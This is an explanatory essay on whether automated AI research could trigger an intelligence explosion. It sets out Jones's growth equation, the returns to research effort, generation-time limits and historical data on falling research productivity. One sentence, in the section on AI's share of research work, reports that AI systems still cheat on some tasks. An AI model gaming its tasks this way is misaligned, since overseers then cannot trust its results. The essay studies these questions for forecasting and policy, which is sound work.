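# Why the intelligence explosion is disputed: returns to research effort and the falling cost of computing

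## What is an intelligence explosion, and what do people dispute about it?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Better systems do more and better research, which produces still better systems, and the cycle repeats. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceleration that would squeeze years of advances into months or less. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the methods behind today's AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. The group thinks the possibility is serious enough for governments to start preparing now. Others who follow the field closely think an explosion is unlikely, or at least not imminent.

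### Good's argument and its hidden step

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

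Good's premises do not justify the word "unquestionably", because they establish only that there would be one better machine, and an explosion needs a long series of them. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left this repetition implicit. The series also has to keep up its pace, which the premises do not guarantee. Suppose that the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and designs a successor that scores 150. The successor designs a machine that scores 25 points more, the next design adds 12.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it could, but none ever reaches 200. Or suppose that each machine is half again as capable as its predecessor, but each design takes twice as long as the one before because the easy ideas are gone. Ability then grows without limit, but the gain per year keeps shrinking.

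The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated it as a question about returns on investment and illustrated it with a nuclear pile. The reaction in a pile grows if each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it produces fewer. In the first pile, in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down. Fermi had calculated beforehand roughly when the pile would cross the threshold. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI research, so Yudkowsky sketched several possible worlds. In the "fizzle", each modest gain requires exponentially more computing power and little happens.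 In the "combustion", AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy, and people have some chance to react. In the "explosion", an AI quickly uses its gains to improve itself further, with large returns.

The comparison with a nuclear pile is limited, and Yudkowsky meant it as a simple starting point, not as an argument by analogy. In a pile with a constant multiplication factor above one, the reaction grows by the same percentage every minute. AI progress already looks roughly like that, and the dispute is about whether the percentage would start to rise.

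### Where AI progress comes from

AI systems improve through better software, better chips and more chips. "Software" here includes algorithms, training data, code and the way a company organises its research. AI research could feed back into all of these, though at very different speeds.

The feedback loop is short for software. When an AI system finds a cheaper way to train the next model, the company can put that model to work on the next problem almost at once. The loop is much longer for better chips. AI already helps engineers design chips, and it could devise new tools and processes for making them, but a factory still has to produce each new design. More chips could come from robots that take over parts of chip production, or from companies spending their AI revenue on more hardware. Either way, factories and data centres take years to build.

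Because of this difference in speed, much of the recent debate concerns a *software intelligence explosion*. In this scenario, all progress comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, so it doesn't have to wait for construction.

### The quantities in the argument

*Compute* means computing power, or the number of operations that computers perform. A thousand chips, each running at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days.

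*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute that a model needs to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute needed doubles the efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 better algorithms had cut by a factor of 700 the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

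*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses three times as many operations and algorithms that are four times as efficient, effective compute rises twelvefold, meaning the old algorithms would have needed twelve times the old compute to produce an equally good model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used effective compute to define "acceleration" precisely enough to forecast it. Its *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in any two years before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, progress that used to take a year would take four months.

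*Research effort* is the combined input of human researchers, AI systems that do research, and the compute on which they run experiments. *Research productivity* is the rate of technical progress divided by that effort. Suppose 1,000 researchers at a laboratory double algorithmic efficiency in a year. The next doubling also takes a year, but it needs 1,500 researchers and 50 per cent more compute for their experiments. Research effort has risen by 50 per cent and research productivity has fallen by a third, while the rate of progress has stayed the same.

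Progress can continue despite falling research productivity if research effort grows fast enough to offset it. Human effort grows slowly, because people take decades to raise and train. If AI systems do the research, effort could grow as fast as software and chips improve. The old question of whether ideas get harder to find is therefore unusual in AI, because progress in the field could also increase the effort available for further research.

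### Three outcomes under one name

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency now doubles every twelve months, and that AI systems begin to take over the research.

AI systems might double the speed of the work only once. The next doubling would then take six months, and so would every doubling after it, because the improved systems would not speed up the work any further. This one-time speed-up would still matter a great deal to anyone living through it.

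The doublings might instead take twelve months, then six, then four, then three. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*: AI systems alone keep progress speeding up while outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stay constant. The acceleration can be slight. If the first doubling took twelve months and each later one took 99 per cent as long as the one before, a doubling would still take about eleven months after nearly ten years. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion. It is not sufficient, because the acceleration must also be steep and last.

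In some models, growth becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes only four years in total (2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...), so computers in the model become infinitely fast after four years.

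Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in the real world. Chips have physical limits, a new generation of them takes time to make, and past doublings have needed growing amounts of labour and capital. The model must therefore stop describing reality before the date on which it predicts infinite growth. Accelerating growth also doesn't have to become infinite in a finite time. If the nth doubling takes twelve months divided by n, the first four doublings take twelve, six, four and three months. The intervals keep shrinking, but their sum increases without limit, so growth eventually exceeds every exponential curve but is still finite on every date.

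These differences are easy to miss because researchers use the same term in different senses. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months. The first group could therefore deny that an explosion will happen while the second affirms it, even if they agree on the facts. The second, broader sense matters more in practice, because a tenfold acceleration would be enough to overwhelm most institutions even if it later levelled off.

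The term "recursive self-improvement" is used even more loosely. Ord applies it to feedback that fizzles out, feedback that only multiplies the speed of progress, and feedback that produces an explosion. A 2026 note by METR found that some writers use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. This definition depends on who does the work rather than how fast progress is, so a system could meet it and still run into diminishing returns, improving more slowly with each generation.

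AI does not yet have that autonomy, but it does much of the work. Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. AI systems completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. The systems still cheat on some tasks and fail at others that experienced researchers can do. An outside analysis found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

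### The two disputes

The feedback from AI to AI research therefore exists, but people dispute how strong it is. Much of the dispute is about the *returns to research effort*, which economists write as *r*. This is the number of times a technology doubles, over the long run, for each doubling of research effort. If effort has to double twice to double algorithmic efficiency once, *r* is one half. In the simplest models, full automation leads to lasting acceleration only if *r* is greater than one. People disagree about whether *r* is greater than one for AI research, and whether it would stay above one once AI systems did all the research.

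Chan and colleagues, who include Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, two of the main modellers of a software explosion, think the preliminary evidence favours one. Yudkowsky defended the possibility of an explosion long before there was any such evidence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has more recently come to expect automated research to compress a great deal of progress into a single year. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam disputes that an explosion is imminent. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but they do not rule it out for the near future.

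These camps are closer together than their labels suggest. Patel also hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50 per cent that an explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil, the sceptic, put the chance at around 20 per cent.

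The other dispute is about hardware. Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, and if the returns to software research are too low to sustain an intelligence explosion, growth in compute would have to make up the difference. Companies can buy more chips for a while, but their spending can't outgrow the economy forever. In the long run, growth in compute depends largely on *compute per dollar*, the computing performance that a dollar of hardware spending buys after inflation. For decades, compute per dollar rose mainly through *transistor scaling*, in which manufacturers made transistors smaller and fitted more of them on a chip, the trend that Moore's law describes. Transistor scaling has slowed, and people disagree about how much other improvements can replace it.

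Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues were hopeful in "There's plenty of room at the Top", a 2020 *Science* paper on finding gains in computer performance after Moore's law. Ord is more doubtful that hardware could drive an explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that the growth of compute may run into its own limits. The role of hardware progress depends on the returns to software research. If those returns are high enough, an explosion could begin on existing chips, and cheaper computing would mainly affect how far it goes. If they are too low, software alone cannot sustain the acceleration, and the case for an explosion depends on hardware.

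## How strong must the feedback be for AI progress to keep speeding up?

When AI systems do AI research on a fixed stock of chips, better software speeds up progress by letting the same chips do more research. But each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows further progress. Most models of an intelligence explosion represent these opposing effects with an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised to explain economic growth.

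### Jones's equation

Around 1990, leading growth models made the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of researchers. Twice as many researchers should then have meant twice the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies did not fit this prediction and proposed a model with diminishing returns. Its central equation, in the notation that AI modellers now use, is

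*dA/dt* = *δ* × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

*A* is the level of technology, and *dA/dt* is the amount by which it improves per unit of time. *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is a constant for how productive each one is. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = *δ* × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the speed of progress depends on the number of people working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones thought λ was probably below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 per cent.

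The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. Earlier discoveries can also help later researchers, and β measures the net effect. If β = 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* cuts its growth rate by 29 per cent. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 17 months and the one after that takes 24.

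Growth can stay steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising. In the long run, technology then grows λ/β times as fast as the research workforce. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research effort.

### When AI systems do the research

In Jones's model, the supply of researchers depends on the human population. Models of a software explosion replace the people with AI systems. Suppose that *A* is the efficiency with which AI systems run, so that when *A* doubles, chips that used to run 10,000 AI researchers can run 20,000 equally able ones. The research workforce is then proportional to *A*, because the stock of chips is fixed. Putting *A* in the place of *L* gives

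growth rate = *c* × *A*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup> = *c* × *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

where the constant *c* includes the number of chips. Each doubling of *A* doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>. It also makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2<sup>β</sup>. Progress speeds up if the first factor is larger, so λ must be greater than β, and *r* must be greater than 1. If λ and β are exactly equal, growth is exponential at a constant rate.

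If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7 per cent less time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the eleventh takes six. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes about 7 per cent more time than the last, and the eleventh takes two years if the first again takes 12 months. Progress never stops, and *A* still grows a thousandfold in about 14 years, but there is no explosion even though AI systems do all the research.

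The simple condition assumes, among other things, that AI systems do all the research, so that doubling *A* doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition, in which *r* multiplied by two other elasticities must exceed 1. The first is the percentage by which AI capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent, and the second is the percentage by which research effort rises when capabilities rise by 1 per cent. If people still do part of the work and the product of these two elasticities is one half, *r* must exceed 2.

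The simple model also assumes that research needs only thinking. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, warns that the model overstates the case for an explosion if progress also depends on experiments whose computing needs do not fall as software improves. On the other hand, the model's assumption of a fixed stock of chips is conservative, since more chips would also mean more AI researchers. Epoch AI also notes that some measurements track how efficiently AI models train or learn from examples, whereas *A* in the simple model is how efficiently they run.

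In the model, greater efficiency makes the AI researchers more numerous but no more able, so Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is less favourable to an explosion. It calculates separate returns for efficiency and for capability, and in its model both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur, so an ever larger number of AI researchers cannot make up for low returns to capability.

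### Direction and pace

Whether progress speeds up depends on *r*, but how quickly it speeds up depends on the difference λ − β. Progress can therefore speed up at quite different rates in two technologies with the same *r*. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months in each case.

| λ | β | *r* = λ/β | λ − β | 1 + λ − β | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
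| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 12, 11.6, 11.2, 10.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 12, 12.9, 13.8, 14.8 |

The growth rate doubles after ten doublings of *A* in the first row of the table and after twenty in the second, although *r* is the same in both. Chan and colleagues illustrate much faster acceleration with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so that each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. The growth rate is then ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings, when software is some 360 times as efficient. In the first row, the same speed-up takes 33 doublings, or a ten-billionfold gain in efficiency, so an *r* slightly above 1 doesn't guarantee an explosion.

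The difference λ − β also determines when growth in the model becomes infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives the time remaining as 1 divided by the product of λ − β and the current growth rate. In the first row, *A* initially grows at about 67 per cent a year, compounded continuously, so the time remaining is 1/(0.1 × 0.67), or about 15 years. Halving λ − β would roughly double that time.

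The 1 + λ − β column gives the exponent of *A* in the equation for *dA/dt* once AI systems do the research. Ord calls this exponent *r*, but economists use *r* for λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because they exceed 1 under the same conditions, but their values usually differ (1.2 and 1.1 in the first row). They agree when β is 1, and both are about 1.39 with Chan and colleagues' numbers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the same threshold as φ + λ > 1, where φ is 1 − β. In their model, this condition applies when AI labour can readily replace experimental compute.

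### Can progress accelerate without becoming infinite?

In the equation above, if λ is even slightly greater than β, growth becomes infinite on a definite date. The equation does not allow growth to keep accelerating without becoming infinite. Ord objected in August 2026 that this result follows from the form of the equation, in which the rate of improvement is a power of *A*. Economists use powers because they are convenient, and nobody has shown that AI research follows one.

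Suppose instead that the rate of improvement is some unknown function of *A*. Each small gain then takes a time equal to the size of the gain divided by the rate at that level. Adding up these times from today's level to infinity gives the time *A* takes to become infinite. This total is finite if the rate is proportional to *A*<sup>1.001</sup>, but infinite if the rate is proportional to *A* log *A*. In the second case, *A* grows faster than exponentially, because its logarithm grows exponentially, but it never becomes infinite.

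Ord gives an example of how *A* log *A* could arise. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, each one's contribution might rise with the logarithm of *A* because they learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed the same form in a 2003 exchange with Vernor Vinge and Hans Moravec. Although Kurzweil is closely associated with the idea of a technological "singularity", he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

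Ord concedes that this objection would be little more than a footnote by itself. Only a narrow range of functions lies between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, and a little duplication of effort could push research out of that range. But the objection does limit what anyone can infer from measurements. If the rate of improvement is *A* log *A*, then at a level of about 22,000 a 1 per cent rise in *A* raises the rate of improvement by 1.1 per cent. This is the same response as in the first row of the table, where growth becomes infinite. The difference appears only later, when the response under *A* log *A* drifts down towards 1 per cent instead of staying at 1.1.

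### Generation time

Ord's other, stronger objection is that the equation treats feedback as continuous, so that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, an AI system has to devise a better training method, and the company has to train a new model with it, before the new model can take over the research. The *generation time* is the length of this cycle.

Suppose that each generation takes three months. The first doubles *A*, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on. After two years *A* is about 69 billion times its starting value, and growth is still accelerating. But only eight generations have passed, and each multiplied *A* by a finite amount. However large the gains become, *A* can't become infinite in a finite time if every generation takes the same amount of time.

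For *A* to become infinite by a certain date, infinitely many generations must occur before that date. Their lengths must therefore shrink fast enough for the total to be finite. Halving each time, as the doubling times do in Solomonoff's example, is fast enough, but shrinking in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 is not. If the lengths do shrink fast enough, *A* becomes infinite even when each generation adds less than the one before, as long as the sum of the additions has no upper bound.

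Doubling times cannot show whether *A* will become infinite, because they combine the length of a generation with the size of its gain. In the example with three-month generations, the doubling time falls from three months to one and a half, then to one, and keeps falling towards zero, but *A* never becomes infinite. Ord therefore suggests that regulators could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

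Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some feedback loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips. Improving the main training process takes months. An AI system can, in seconds, redesign its scaffold, the software that directs how a model works through a task. But the scaffold accounts for only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and the gains from redesigning it would probably run out soon if the model stayed the same.

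On this view, progress in an intelligence explosion would start out exponential, at the pace of human research. The growth rate would climb as AI systems took over the research and generation times fell. Once generation times could fall no further, progress might be exponential again, at a steady but much higher rate, until *A* neared some upper limit and levelled off.

### How the modellers answer

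Chan and colleagues treat the date when their model reaches infinite progress as the point where the model breaks down, not as a forecast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar warning about the equations in *Superintelligence* (2014), one of which becomes infinite after 18 months. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Bostrom wrote that intelligence cannot be infinite and that the equations were "intended for illustration only".

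Tom Davidson had considered generation time before Ord's paper, in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that describes its conclusions as tentative. His rough central estimate was that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the time they spend training each new model. They can do this by using one further doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, rather than a better model in the same time. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so retraining slows the acceleration but does not stop it.

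Retraining causes a longer delay if automation comes suddenly, while training is still slow. Davidson also built a simple model in which the first training run takes 100 days and software initially doubles about every month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. With one set of assumptions, the model reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. If the first run takes 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time rather than tripling it. An explosion within a few months would therefore require training runs that are already short, or large gains from methods that need no retraining, such as better prompts and tools.

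These calculations rebut the claim that retraining would prevent acceleration, but not Ord's claim that generation times have a floor. Davidson assumes that developers can keep shortening training runs by spreading the work over more chips, and says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't. But a floor might not take effect for a long time. If no training run could take less than a week, developers starting from 100 days could still halve the time nearly four times. With six doublings of efficiency for each halving, software would be about eight million times as efficient, and progress about 14 times as fast, before the floor stopped the acceleration. So Ord's argument rules out infinite growth, but not an explosion in the broader sense.

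### Where growth would end

In Jones's equation, ideas get harder to find but never run out. Real technologies have limits, though, and progress might stop well short of the best possible intelligence. Ord lists several reasons: even the best neural network might be far less capable than some other design, silicon chips have a maximum efficiency, and training data contain little about some subjects. The growth equation can represent such a limit with an extra term that eventually cancels the growth but is negligible at first, so the limit would be hard to predict from early measurements.

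Acceleration could also end because AI systems improve only part of the technology. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI research improves. If each process uses half of the total computation at the start, making the first one need a million times less cuts the total only by about half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI systems could improve the second process too, a pattern they call a "growth spurt". Similarly, if a piece of code runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, it can improve only by a factor of two.

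Some models of a software explosion include such a limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, assumes that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI systems fully automate AI research. At the recent pace of progress, gains of that size would take 6 to 16 years. Nobody knows how efficient AI software can become, and the assumed limit strongly affects the size of an explosion. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 held up to the limit, progress would be about four times as fast after 6 factors of ten and about forty times as fast after 16.

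## Has research become less productive, and does that rule out an explosion?

In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that research gets harder too quickly for a technological singularity to be near. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that the 21st century would bring "20,000 years of progress (at today's rate)", as quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast chips, and to write that software people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045, Kurzweil's date, would take a huge acceleration of science, but Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake". They wrote, in a passage quoted in Kling's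 *The Complexity Brake*, that scientists need increasingly specialised knowledge and increasingly complicated theories as they go deeper into any natural system.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Part of Allen's case has since lost its force, because developers trained today's language models on text without first working out how the brain works. But the complexity brake could apply to any research. In Jones's equation, it amounts to the claim that β is greater than zero, and an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. The brake could therefore be real but too weak to prevent an explosion, and Allen and Greaves did not quantify it.

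### Measuring research productivity

The best-known numbers come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. Jones is the economist whose equation the modellers use. Even Guzey, who criticises the paper, considers it the most influential work on the question. The paper generally measures progress by a technology's percentage growth rate. It measures effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If a company's research budget doubles while that wage also doubles, its effort has not changed.

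Jones had earlier concluded from studying whole economies that research has diminishing returns. Some economists doubted this because an economy makes more kinds of products as it grows, so the number of researchers per product might stay the same even as the total rises. Bloom and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at individual technologies.

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the research effort behind this from the research spending of more than 35 companies, using patent records to work out how much of it concerned semiconductors. Effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because transistor counts kept growing at the same rate, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year.

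US crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Bui's (2025) slides on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reproduce the paper's results for four crops. Research on better corn seed grew 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, but yield growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 52. Cotton was an exception, with research productivity rising by 1.3 per cent a year if research effort includes work on crop protection, such as pesticides.

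For medicines, Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs US regulators approved each year. Research effort rose ninefold from 1970 to 2014. Productivity fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then partly recovered, and by 2014 it was down by a factor of 5 from 1970. Counting gives minor and major drugs equal weight, so they also measured the years of life saved from particular diseases. By the end of the period, breast cancer research produced 16 times as many publications on clinical trials, but the years of life saved per publication had fallen by a factor of 23.

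For the whole US economy, they measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Research productivity by this measure fell by 5.1 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015, so it halved about every 14 years.

### Why a steep fall can go with high returns

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet chips had far higher returns to research effort, *r*. Chip research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled 21.5 times over the same period. That is about 5 doublings in transistor count for each doubling of effort, so *r* is about 5.

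Bloom and colleagues reach the same result through β, which they calculate by assuming that λ is 1 and dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, the fall is 6.8 per cent and the growth is 35 per cent, the continuously compounded rate for doubling every two years. β is then about 0.2, and *r*, which is 1/β when λ is 1, is again about 5. The economy's technology grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year, so β is a little over 3 and *r* is about 0.3.

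The yearly fall in research productivity is misleading by itself because it depends on how fast effort grows. If a technology improves at a steady rate, productivity falls as fast as effort rises, whether the returns are high or low. Chip companies increased their effort quickly, and chips improved enormously as a result.

The *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) allows a comparison across more fields. In the version below, Bloom and colleagues assume that wages for researchers of constant ability rose one percentage point a year faster than wages for college graduates, because the average graduate may have become less talented as more people went to college. The last column is 1/β, rounded.

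| Technology | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Productivity of chip manufacturing | 1975–2011 | −4.6% | 0.3 | 3 |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | −10.1% | 1.0 | 1 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 | 0.2 |

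Research productivity fell in every row, but *r* ranges from about 0.2 to about 5. Productivity fell most slowly in US agriculture, yet *r* there is still well below 1. The value for chips stays high when effort is counted in other ways. Among the variants Bui lists, the narrowest count of semiconductor research grew 8-fold, which would put *r* at about 7, and a broad count grew 26-fold, which would put it at 4.6. If Intel's research alone is used to represent the whole industry's, effort grew 347-fold, and *r* is still about 2.5.

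If the workforce stayed constant, even a β of 0.2 would cut the growth rate by about 13 per cent with each doubling. The high *r* for chips could therefore lead to acceleration only if better chips also added to the workforce, as they would if they ran AI researchers.

### Chips or the whole economy?

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas have shaped much of the thinking about intelligence explosions, said in a 2023 interview on Patel's podcast, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that computing performance per dollar rose about a millionfold over the period Bloom and colleagues studied, while the labour needed to keep it rising grew 18-fold. If AI systems could replace the scientists and engineers, Shulman argued, a million times as much computing would supply roughly a million times as many workers, making the need for 18 times as many "trivial". Shulman had done a similar analysis about ten years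 earlier at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, using data mainly from Intel.

Shulman concludes that each doubling of labour produced four to five doublings of computing. One of them would offset the increased difficulty of research, and the rest would speed up research. Suppose the first doubling of the technology takes 12 months. In the simple model with λ at 1 and β at 0.2, so that *r* is 5, the next three doublings take 6.9, 4.0 and 2.3 months. If λ is only 0.6 and *r* is still 5, they take 8.6, 6.2 and 4.4 months. With λ at 1 and β at 3, which is close to the figure for the whole economy, the second doubling takes four years and the third takes sixteen.

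Shulman's example is only approximate, partly because Bloom and colleagues measured transistors per chip rather than computing per dollar. Returns to chip research have also probably fallen as transistor scaling has slowed, though Shulman thinks they have fallen less than people might expect, because research effort has grown more slowly too. Shulman also says that any other necessary input would eventually become a bottleneck. For example, the doubling times above leave out the years it takes to build a chip factory.

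The philosopher David Thorstad instead treats the 18-fold figure as evidence against an explosion. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument, AI systems might do research faster than people, but the easy discoveries would still be gone. This is true, but it shows only that β is positive. The chip data imply that a β of 0.2 would still allow plenty of acceleration, so the 18-fold figure alone cannot support Thorstad's conclusion.

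Thorstad has a better reason for expecting low returns in AI. The Global Priorities Institute describes AI progress as dependent on search, computation, storage and other components, each with many parts. If one is hard to improve, it can hold back all the others. On this view, AI is more like an economy, whose growth depends on many technologies at once, than like the transistor count, which measures one thing. Shulman uses chips as his example because AI workers run on the computing power they provide. Unlike better corn, which does not produce more plant breeders, twice as many computers can run twice as many copies of an AI worker.

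Some critics doubt that chip research became harder at all. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft of the paper, asks why exponential growth should be the standard. The draft estimated that the number of researchers had grown 25-fold. By the comment's count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, a 32-million-fold increase. It finds it unsurprising that the next doubling takes 25 times as many people as the first. In the published figures, transistor counts grew about 3-million-fold from 1971 to 2014, while research effort grew 18-fold. In absolute numbers, a researcher at the end of the period added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as one at the start.

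If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the technology, the percentage growth rate rises whenever the absolute gain per researcher rises. When λ is 1, this happens if β is less than 1, which is the same condition as *r* being above 1. Chip research easily meets this condition, but research in the whole economy does not, because with a β of 3 each doubling of technology cuts the absolute gain per researcher to a quarter. Chollet, who works on AI, takes a view of science in *The Singularity is not coming* that is closer to the economy's record. He sees roughly linear progress in every familiar field and expects a self-improving AI to stagnate.

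The test only works if technology is measured in a unit that feeds back into research. Someone could double the *r* for chips by measuring the square root of the effort, or halve it by measuring the square root of the transistor count. Neither change would affect the likelihood of an explosion, because the measured feedback from technology to research effort would change to match. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived accounts for this by multiplying *r* by the strength of that feedback. With an *r* of 5, progress would speed up as long as a 1 per cent improvement in chips raised research effort by more than 0.2 per cent. With the economy's *r* of 0.3, the same improvement in technology would have to raise effort by more than 3 per cent. Shulman's assumption that twice the computing means twice the workforce implies a 1 per cent rise. If the *r* for chips applies, progress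 would speed up even if the true figure were much lower, but if the economy's *r* applies, progress would not speed up even if Shulman's assumption were right.

### What the historical data leave out

Only a very large error could overturn the finding that research productivity has fallen. Research effort in most of the data doubles every 10 to 15 years. For productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate of technology would have had to double just as often, and nobody has observed anything like that. The result also doesn't depend on measuring effort in money. In US manufacturing, where Bloom and colleagues could count scientists directly, research productivity fell by 6 per cent a year. When they counted researchers across the industrialised countries instead of US spending, the decline for the whole economy was about as large or larger.

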